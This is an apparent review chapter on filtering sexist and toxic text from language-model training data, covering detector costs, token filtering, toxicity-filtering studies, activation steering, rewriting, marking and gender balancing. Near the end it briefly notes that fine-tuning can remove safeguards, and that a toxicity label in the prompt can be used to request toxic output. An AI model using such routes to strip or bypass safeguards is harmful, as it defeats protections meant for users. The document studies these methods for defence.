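*Common Corpus* reports that Celadon takes 5 minutes to score 100,000 passages, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, takes 3.4 hours. At these speeds, scoring 10 billion passages would take Celadon about 8,300 hours of computing time, or nearly a year on one machine, and Llama 340,000 hours, or about 39 years. Developers divide such work among many machines, but they still pay for every hour. Long documents contain several passages each, so a collection has more passages to score than documents.

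A compromise is to use a fast detector for most texts and a slower one for difficult cases. *When in Doubt, Consult* (2025) describes a sexism detector in which a small classifier handles the clear cases and a language model plays several experts who each judge the doubtful ones. The detector achieved the best published results on almost all the EXIST 2025 and EDOS tasks. If a developer sent 5 percent of the 10 billion passages to Llama, the two stages together would take about 25,000 hours at the speeds above, instead of 340,000.

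This arrangement depends on the fast detector assigning low confidence to the comments it is likely to misjudge. If it confidently scores a condescending compliment as harmless, the comment never goes to the slower model. The small detectors tested on MuDAS were poor at predicting which comments would divide annotators, so many difficult cases might not reach the second stage.

Human review is far more expensive still. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that people would have to read at least 10 percent of all tweets to catch more than 80 percent of the hateful ones. The same share of a 10-billion-document corpus is a billion documents, which would take more than 8,000 people a full working year to read at one minute each.

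### Deleting tokens instead of documents

All of these filters delete whole documents, so a developer can lose a long, otherwise useful page because of one bad paragraph. Rathi and Radford tested a method that removes individual tokens instead. They tried to stop models from learning medicine while preserving related subjects, such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that their models were too small to acquire.

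They compared document deletion with two ways of filtering tokens:

- With loss masking, the model can read the medical tokens as context, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them.
- With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it.

To train a token detector, they needed labels for individual tokens, which human annotators rarely provide. They obtained them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal representations into thousands of separate features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. The method had four steps:

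1. They took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2, a Google model, and had a language model describe what each feature responded to. Another language model picked out the features related to medicine, and about 600 remained after the researchers discarded those with unreliable descriptions.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. In the phrase "insert the catheter", this can label all three words and not just the last.
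4. They used the labels to train a much smaller detector, because running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have cost too much.

The final detector used a model with 224 million parameters and had an F1 of 0.894 on educational web pages, compared with 0.812 for a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. The smaller model did better partly because the researchers had pretrained it on medical papers and educational web pages. A developer might also get a better sexism detector from a small model trained on relevant text than from a larger general one, although this again requires a model that has learned from sexist text.

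Rathi and Radford then trained 521-million-parameter language models on data filtered at many thresholds. For the same reduction in medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than deleting documents did.

They also trained models of different sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and found that filtering was more effective in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document deletion, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but their scores on science subjects outside biology and medicine, and on non-science subjects, did not noticeably fall.

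These models are tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples that filtering misses.

Token removal produced the improvement in learning to refuse medical questions. The model trained on data from which whole documents had been deleted refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. The researchers think token removal makes the task easy because the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The filtered models were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which requires knowledge of medicine.

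### Noisy labels and disputed boundaries

Rathi and Radford also tested how labeling errors affect filtering. Their best detector already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11 percent of tokens. When they randomly reversed some of the detector's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though further increases had smaller and smaller effects.

A developer with a poor detector can compensate by lowering its threshold until it catches nearly everything unwanted. Rathi and Radford found that this worked increasingly well in larger models, which could still learn the wanted subjects from what remained. But aggressive filtering also made the models worse overall, and a developer needs enough computation to make up for this.

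A token detector trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly less well than one trained on labels for tokens. This is encouraging for filtering sexist text, because existing datasets label whole posts. Token detectors trained on a weaker detector's flawed labels also outperformed that detector, whereas document detectors trained on such labels did worse than it.

These results are a poor guide to filtering out sexism. People may argue about whether a page on nutrition is medical, but few would dispute that "catheter" is a medical term. Annotators disagree about what sexism is, so a developer can't treat their disagreement as random error around a correct answer. The experiment's errors were also random, whereas a sexism detector would repeatedly miss condescending praise and flag reports of abuse. A larger model can't learn from harmless text that the filter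 always deletes.

Sexism is also harder to locate in particular words. None of the words in "Thank you for all the women who are still sensible" is sexist on its own, so a token filter would have to select the whole sentence. Hiding only "still" would make the sentence harmless, but only a very good detector would select that word.

Token filtering could nevertheless help with long documents. On a forum page with one sexist post and six rebuttals, a developer could filter out the post and keep the rest. Removing the post would leave the rebuttals without context. Loss masking instead keeps the post in the model's context while it learns to predict the replies, without training it to produce the post. Rathi and Radford note that masking may let a model form useful representations of the masked text. That is a drawback for dangerous knowledge, but it could be an advantage for a model that needs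 to recognise sexism. Their experiments covered only medicine, so they did not test this for sexism.

### The price of lost text

A wrongful deletion matters less if the model would have learned little from the document. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that models can benefit even from text that developers normally throw away. They applied five standard filters to a Common Crawl sample of about 670 million tokens, and the filters kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text. These filters select for English, low repetition and general quality, not for harmlessness.

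Small models did better when trained on filtered text. But models with at least 330 million parameters, when trained for enough passes over the same text, did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions. Larger models even benefited from extra web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, without filters, would become worthwhile at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs at the time. Until then, most developers have more text than they can use, and filtering for quality still makes sense. The loss from deleting harmless text should grow as computing power outpaces the supply of new text.

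The study measured how well models predicted ordinary and educational writing, not whether they produced sexist text, so it doesn't support keeping sexist documents. It suggests only that wrongly deleted documents may have value for training even if they are badly written or repetitive.

A sexism filter would also remove much less than these quality filters do. Even with its 198 million mistakes, the filter in the opening example deletes under 3 percent of the corpus. A developer with enough spare text can replace the lost quantity. Chen and colleagues did this by drawing their filtered data from a larger pool, so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered data. The content is harder to replace, because if the filter deletes a woman's account of harassment at work, its replacement will probably be about something else.

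## What filtering does to the model that is trained on the result

Developers filter a corpus to change how a model behaves, so the direct way to test a filter is to train one model on the filtered text and another on the original, then compare them. Researchers have run this test several times for toxicity. None of the experiments below filtered for sexism alone, and most measured toxic output.

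### Less toxic output, at a price

For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each. One learned from C4, and the other three from versions of C4 that left out documents the Perspective API had scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. Each model then wrote 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts taken from web text. The middle columns show how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

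| Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Loss on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.37 |
| 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.42 |
| 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.48 |
| 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.66 |

Filtering clearly made the models less toxic, and human raters agreed. But the thresholds were very strict. Only 0.6 percent of C4's documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, partly because the word list had already removed many pages. The strictest filter deleted 78 percent of the documents, so most of what it removed was probably harmless.

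Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted C4 about as badly as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its loss rose most on toxic documents, by 34 percent, compared with 7 percent on the least toxic ones. A developer might welcome a model that predicts toxic text badly, but filtering also worsened predictions of text about particular groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but it raised the one for actresses more. It also worsened predictions of African American English more than those of White-aligned English.

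Welbl and colleagues trace these gaps to the detector's skewed errors. A developer who used such a detector to protect women could get a model that writes less well about them.

The same errors make a heavily filtered model's toxicity scores hard to interpret. When filtering was strong, raters judged that most of the continuations Perspective scored above 0.75 were harmless. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might mostly teach a model to avoid that word.

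Welbl and colleagues also noticed that the strictest filter made a model slightly less useful for detecting toxicity. A classifier built on the model's representations had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 without filtering. Longpre and colleagues studied this effect more thoroughly with 1.5-billion-parameter models. They fine-tuned every pretrained model on labelled examples from several datasets of offensive and hateful text, then tested how well it recognised new ones. The models pretrained on the most heavily filtered corpora produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it.

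The heavier filters also made the models worse at answering questions that had nothing to do with toxicity. The average score hardly changed with a threshold of 0.95, which kept 98 percent of C4, but fell by 2.7 percent with a threshold of 0.3, which kept 61 percent. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some of this loss may come from having less text. But when they instead deleted the 8 percent of documents that Perspective rated least toxic, the average score rose by 1.7 percent and toxicity detection was the best on every dataset, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

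Nontoxic documents also affect how toxic a model's output is. When Longpre and colleagues removed Wikipedia, which made up only 2 percent of the Pile, toxic output rose by about 4 percent. Removing books, which made up 7 percent, reduced toxic output by about 6 percent and slightly weakened the model's ability to detect toxicity. Books contain a lot of profanity and sex, but few people would call most of them toxic.

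### Adding abuse and then steering away from it

These experiments tested models straight after pretraining, or after training for a specific test, and the results seemed to leave developers with a choice between a model that produces less abuse and one that recognises it better. Most people, however, use models that developers have adjusted to behave well. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by four researchers at Harvard, examines pretraining and later adjustment together.

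Researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same 20 billion tokens of C4. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse, in amounts ranging from 0 to 25 percent. The posts didn't replace any of the C4 text, so every model saw the same amount of clean text. They trained each version twice.

The researchers examined what the models had learned using probes, simple classifiers trained to tell toxic texts from harmless ones using only the numbers inside one part of a model. They trained one probe for each of a model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. For the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text, the probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than for the model trained with none, but more of them were especially accurate.

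This matters because of how the researchers then adjusted the models. Their main method, called steering, takes the 30 most accurate heads and shifts their numbers away from toxicity each time the model produces a token. Steering works best if the direction for toxicity is not also the direction for something else. If each feature *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1, the researchers define its entanglement as

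entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| for any other feature *j*.

Suppose the directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary have a dot product of 0.8. Shifting the model one unit away from toxicity then also shifts it 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary. With a dot product of 0.1, the side effect would be only 0.1 units. In a toy model that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the training data overlapped more with other features, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. A model trained on almost no abuse may therefore have no direction for abuse that is separate enough from other features to steer along without side effects.

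The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10 percent 4chan text, the mix that gave the best results. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts are sets of prompts, and the scores run from 0 to 100. The loss is for ordinary web text.

| Steering | 4chan text | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
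| Weak | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Adding 4chan text to the training data made the model more toxic than one trained only on C4 when neither was steered, but less toxic when both were steered, at any strength. Toxicity after steering began to rise again when 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training data, though it stayed below that of the C4-only model.

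Comparing rows with the same steering strength makes the 4chan model's advantage look more consistent than it is, because steering damaged that model's general predictions more than the C4 model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model resulted in similar losses, 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. The case for 4chan text is better when steering is weak, because the weakly steered 4chan model had lower toxicity scores on both sets of prompts than even the C4 model with medium steering. The researchers trained their probes on text from Toxigen, which may help explain why the gains were larger there.

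General ability barely changed before steering. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2 percent with no 4chan text to 32.8 percent with 20 percent, then fell to 31.4 percent with 25 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so these small models scored too close to chance for the test to reveal much.

The researchers can't tell whether the benefit came from the abuse in 4chan posts or from their informal, argumentative, conversational style, because they did not train a comparison model on the same amount of harmless forum text. The "clean" model's training data also contained plenty of polite sexism, which C4's word list doesn't remove. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of removing condescending praise or calm arguments against women's equality.

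### Deleting toxic sentences from a small corpus

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), a study from the University of Cambridge, seems to point the other way. It used a BabyLM, a small model that learns from about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears by the age of 13. One training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so the researchers could train a model repeatedly on altered versions of its corpus.

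Automatic detectors labelled 3.4 percent of the corpus's sentences as toxic or hateful. In a sample of 200, the researchers found that the vast majority really were. They then trained models on three altered corpora:

- In one, they deleted all the toxic sentences.
- In another, they deleted the same number of harmless sentences and kept the toxic ones.
- In the third, a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrote the toxic sentences politely.

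The researchers measured bias with two standard tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to one that contradicts the stereotype. A score of 50 means that the stereotypical sentence gets the higher probability half the time. The tests cover gender, race, religion and other characteristics, so the combined score doesn't measure sexism alone.

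Deleting the toxic sentences clearly reduced bias and slightly reduced performance on tests of grammar and basic knowledge. Deleting harmless sentences reduced performance by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much. More capable models tend to score as more biased, with a correlation of 0.83 between performance and bias across the nine BabyLMs that Trhlik and colleagues examined. Without the comparison with deleting harmless sentences, the drop in bias might therefore have meant only that the model had become worse at language. Rewriting the toxic sentences slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little.

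Trhlik and colleagues plot these results without stating the size of the differences. They repeated training with different random starting points only for a separate experiment on balancing gender, so the measured effect of deletion may come from a single run. Theirs is still the best-controlled test of whether removing toxic text itself reduces stereotyping.

### Why the results differ

The two studies have consistent results for models that nobody has adjusted after pretraining. In Olmo-1B, adding toxic text made the output more toxic, and in the BabyLM, removing toxic text reduced the preference for stereotypes. The benefit of 4chan text appeared only when the Harvard researchers prompted, steered or further trained their models, which Trhlik and colleagues didn't do in their toxicity experiments. A developer who releases a model straight from pretraining therefore has good reason to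 delete toxic text. The Harvard study is closer to the situation of someone building an assistant, who has to know what the model will be like after post-training.

The size of any benefit would also depend on how the developer adjusts the model, and two methods are common in post-training. In models trained on example answers, 10 percent 4chan text reduced toxicity on Toxigen only from 39.3 to 37.6. In models adjusted with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, the same share reduced toxicity from 38.9 to 27.5.

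The studies also measured different things. The Harvard researchers did not report whether their steered models preferred stereotypes, and Trhlik and colleagues did not measure the toxicity of generated text. Steering a model away from toxicity may stop it from generating insults without making it less likely to describe nurses as women. For sexism, the lack of a toxicity measurement is probably the less serious omission, because much sexism is not toxic and a preference for stereotypes is a closer measure of sexism than a Perspective score.

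Size could explain some of the difference. Olmo-1B was trained on well over a hundred times as much text as the BabyLM. A very small model may be unable to learn both a stereotype and the fact that it is a stereotype, so deletion could help it more than it would help a large model. But both models are tiny by late-2026 standards, and neither study shows what would happen in a current one.

The amounts of toxic text also differed. Trhlik and colleagues removed all the toxic sentences, which were 3.4 percent of the total, while the Harvard researchers started from a corpus with very little toxic text and added up to 25 percent. They describe 25 percent as exaggerated and advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. Even if some abusive text is useful, their results don't show that a developer should keep all of it.

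### Sexist associations in harmless text

Even a perfect sexism filter would keep the unobjectionable sentences from which a model learns to associate nurses with women. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this from English Wikipedia. They trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on the whole encyclopaedia and on several altered versions. The table gives the models' StereoSet scores for women and men, where 50 is neutral.

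| Change to Wikipedia | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| Delete sentences flagged as stereotyping women | 55.8 | 57.8 |
| Delete every sentence that mentions women | 49.7 | 57.0 |
| Swap male and female words | 52.9 | 55.4 |

Deleting the flagged sentences hardly changed the score for women. The deletion may not have caused the small drop, because the score fell further, to 55.0, when the researchers instead deleted sentences flagged as stereotyping white people. They trained each model only once, so differences of about a point could be due to chance. The detector had an F1 of 0.98 on a standard set of stereotypical sentences, but it may have missed many stereotypes in an encyclopaedia's more neutral prose.

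Deleting every mention of women brought the score almost exactly to neutral, which suggests that most of the original score came from sentences the detector classified as harmless. But deleting those mentions would be a bad way to make a model fair. A model that had learned nothing about women would also score about 50, the neutral score, because it would have no basis for choosing between a stereotype and its opposite.

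Zheng and colleagues' main finding is that these changes also affect how models treat other groups. After they deleted the sentences that stereotyped women, GPT-2's score for Muslims rose from 56.0 to 57.6, while its score for Christians fell from 60.3 to 53.1. Other changes to the corpus moved the scores in other directions, and the effects on TinyBERT, an even smaller model, often differed from those on GPT-2. The researchers could not find a pattern that would let a developer predict these side effects.

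With one run per setting, some of the side effects are probably due to chance too. The paper compares directions of change and doesn't claim statistical significance. A shift of seven points is harder to attribute to chance, though. Whatever the cause, a developer who filters text about one group should, as Zheng and colleagues advise, check what happens to the others.

The results were similarly mixed for a larger model, Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. After further training on Wikipedia without the sentences that mentioned women, its score for women fell from 70.7 to 66.3, but its scores for Black people and Christians each rose by about 1.3 points. The comparison appears to be with Llama 2 before any further training, so some of the change may come from the extra training on Wikipedia rather than from the missing sentences.

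Stories about animals show how a model can underrepresent women without producing a sexist sentence. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) asked six models to continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. The prompt gave no hint of the animal's sex. Across 23,800 stories, the animal was female in 2.2 percent and male in 40.6 percent. In the rest, the models called the animal "it" or avoided pronouns.

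Of 1,327 people who completed nearly the same story, 13.4 percent made the animal female and 39.8 percent made it male. They saw only the version with the river, for which the models made the animal female 2.8 percent of the time and male 31.6 percent. People's stories had roughly three male animals for every female one, and the models' stories had roughly eleven. The people were readers of an online magazine, so they don't represent the public.

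No sexism filter would delete a story about a fishing bear just because the bear is a "he". Children's books contain many more male animals than female ones, and a model could learn the imbalance from thousands of such stories. Finkley and colleagues suspect that post-training also contributes. GPT-4o made 40 percent of the animals in its stories male, while GPT-5.1, a later model from the same company, made 65 percent male. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests that companies train models to use neutral language when a character's sex is unclear. If so, the training may have replaced many female characters with neutral ones and left most of the male characters unchanged.

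The researchers couldn't test this explanation because they saw only the finished models. Finkley and colleagues acknowledge that differences in pretraining data or model design could also be responsible. To isolate the cause, a researcher would have to give the same prompt to one model before and after post-training. This should be possible with Olmo 3, one of the six models, because its developers have published its training data and intermediate versions.

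### Does a model have to know a prejudice to answer it?

In his short 2021 essay *Filtering vs finetuning*, Jeff Wu argued that developers should generally keep prejudiced text and rely on later training. He used racism as his example but thought the argument applied more widely.

Suppose a developer removes all racist documents and a user then asks the model for an essay defending a racist claim. The model may still write the essay by combining what it learned from other essays and other claims, because filtering has not taught it how to respond to such a request. Wu proposed that a model should instead learn about racism in pretraining and then learn to argue against it. He compared this to raising a child, saying that parents should teach the child about racism and how to combat it instead of keeping the child ignorant.

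He also predicted that filtering would become less effective as models improved. A better model can work out what a racist essay would contain even if it has never read one, and can learn the desired behaviour from fewer examples. He conceded that later training is harder than filtering, because someone must write good examples and decide what the model should say. He also saw this as an advantage, since filtering lets developers avoid a decision they have to make anyway.

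The evidence on toxicity mostly supports the claim that exposure helps a model recognise abuse, although Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text learned to refuse medical questions better. But some users need an explanation rather than a refusal, such as a teacher who asks why a textbook's description of women is condescending, or a teenager who has read that women are naturally less rational and wants to know whether it is true.

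Even for these users, Wu's argument doesn't establish that a model must be trained on sexist documents. A model can learn what sexists believe from histories, court judgments, victims' accounts and feminist criticism, which quote sexist claims and usually explain what is wrong with them. A filter that distinguished using sexist language from mentioning it would keep all of these sources. The argument is much stronger against the filters developers have now, which often delete the criticism and testimony along with the abuse.

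Criticism of sexist text can also teach a model only a limited amount, because critics tend to quote the most striking examples. A moderation tool has to recognise the ordinary ones, including new slang and backhanded compliments that no critic has discussed. How much sexist text a model should be trained on therefore depends partly on what it will be used for. A tool for writing product descriptions needs less of this knowledge than a tool for moderators.

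### Rewriting and marking toxic text

Developers can rewrite a document's offensive passages instead of deleting the document. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model find toxic passages in a corpus and rewrite them while preserving their meaning. For GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probability of toxic output fell from 0.42 to 0.18. The researchers report similar success with three models of about 7 billion parameters. All four models already existed, so the experiment probably shows the effect of further training on rewritten text rather than pretraining on it from the start.

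This large drop in toxicity seems to conflict with the BabyLM experiment, in which rewriting barely reduced bias. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the model that did the rewriting may have introduced its own biases. A simpler possibility is that stereotypes survived because the model had been told to remove toxicity without changing the meaning. A model following that instruction could turn "women are idiots with money" into "women tend to make poorer financial decisions", which would get a much lower toxicity score but still be sexist. This kind of rewriting could convert hostile sexist text into polite sexist text, which is the hardest for detectors to catch.

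Developers could give the rewriting model other instructions, such as to correct a sexist claim or attribute it to someone. That would make real authors appear to say things they didn't write, and it would fill the corpus with the model's opinions. Rewriting might still be reasonable when a long, useful page contains a single insult.

Marking keeps the original words and adds a label. In a method Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed in 2023, a developer adds to each text either its toxicity score or a sentence that labels it toxic or non-toxic. The model learns what kind of text follows each label. When people use the model, the developer adds the label for harmless text to the prompt.

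The Harvard researchers compared both versions with their own method. Writing the score reduced toxicity on Toxigen from 41.4 to 22.0, and adding a sentence reduced it to 19.0. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the two versions scored 28.3 and 30.1, only slightly below the ordinary model's 31.2. Those prompts are designed to draw out toxic continuations, and a label at the beginning may not be enough to counteract them.

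Marking has an advantage over deletion when the detector is unreliable. If a detector wrongly labels a woman's account of an assault as toxic, the model still trains on it. The model may learn to avoid such accounts when prompted for harmless text, but it doesn't lose the information. Labels could also record more than a filter can act on, such as how many annotators considered a text sexist, or whether the author was quoting someone. But anyone who can write the whole prompt can use the toxic label to request toxic text instead.

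### Balancing examples by gender

Balancing needs only a list of gendered words, rather than the detector that rewriting and marking need, because it changes how often women and men appear in each role without judging whether a text is sexist. In the usual method, a program copies each sentence that contains a gendered word and swaps the gender in the copy. For "The nurse finished her shift", it adds "The nurse finished his shift".

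When Trhlik and colleagues did this to the BabyLM corpus, the corpus grew by about 59 percent. Bias fell clearly and consistently across four random starting points. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly but nearly caught up by the end of training. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only a little, so most of the reduction came from the swapping. In a more elaborate method, a language model rewrote passages with a randomly chosen gender or race. This changed 85 percent of the passages, reduced bias even more, and slightly improved performance.

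In the GPT-2 experiment, Zheng and colleagues swapped the words in place instead of adding copies. The score for women moved from 56.3 to 52.9, and the scores for all the other groups also moved towards neutral. This result is puzzling because swapping every gendered word should reverse the associations, so that nurses become men and engineers become women, and push the score below 50. The program may have missed names and other clues to gender, or the test may partly measure something other than learned gender associations. In TinyBERT, the same change moved the scores for both racial groups away from neutral.

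Balancing addresses the associations in harmless text, which deletion leaves in place, but it doesn't remove sexist claims. "Women are too emotional to lead" stays in the corpus, and "Men are too emotional to lead" is added. Swapping genders can also produce falsehoods, such as claims that men campaigned for the right to vote or died in childbirth. The performance tests in the BabyLM study covered grammar and basic knowledge of the world, not historical facts, so they would have missed most of this damage. A developer could limit balancing to fiction and other text where gender doesn't affect the truth, and that might be enough for the animal stories.

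### Changing the model instead of the corpus

Post-training does not require judging billions of documents. The developer writes or collects examples of good answers, perhaps thousands, and can correct a mistake without repeating pretraining. The examples can also cover situations that no filter is designed to handle, such as when a user asks for a sexist joke or quotes a sexist boss.

Developers can also check a model's output before anyone sees it. Welbl and colleagues used a detector to score up to four continuations and returned the first one with a very low toxicity score, or the least toxic one if none was low enough. With harmless prompts, this reduced the rate of toxic output from 44 to 5 percent, whereas the strictest training filter, which deleted 78 percent of the corpus, reduced it only to 17 percent. Using both reduced it to 1 percent. Checking the output also left the model's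 knowledge intact.

The detector's prejudices still matter, and they become harder to notice. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a check accepts at least a share *ε* of the model's texts, it can raise the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by no more than

−ln(*ε*) / *n*.

If the detector accepts at least a quarter of the texts, the average loss per token on a 100-token text can rise by at most ln(4)/100, or 0.014. This limit holds even if the detector rejects every text about actresses. A developer who looked only at the loss would see almost no damage, although the model had nearly stopped producing text about a group of women.

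Adjustments made after pretraining can also be easy to undo. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* cites research by Lee and colleagues (2024) suggesting that direct preference optimisation bypasses the parts of a model that produce toxic text without removing them. It also cites Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that further training can remove a model's safeguards even by accident. This is a serious weakness for an open model, which anyone can download and retrain, but less so for one that people can use only through a company's website.

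Filtering offers some protection here, since a user can't accidentally recover what the model never learned. But someone who wants a sexist model can still train it on sexist text, which is easy to find. The methods also work at different stages, so a developer can combine them. For example, the developer could delete degrading abuse and threats, mark doubtful text, balance fiction, and use post-training to teach the model how to discuss what remains.
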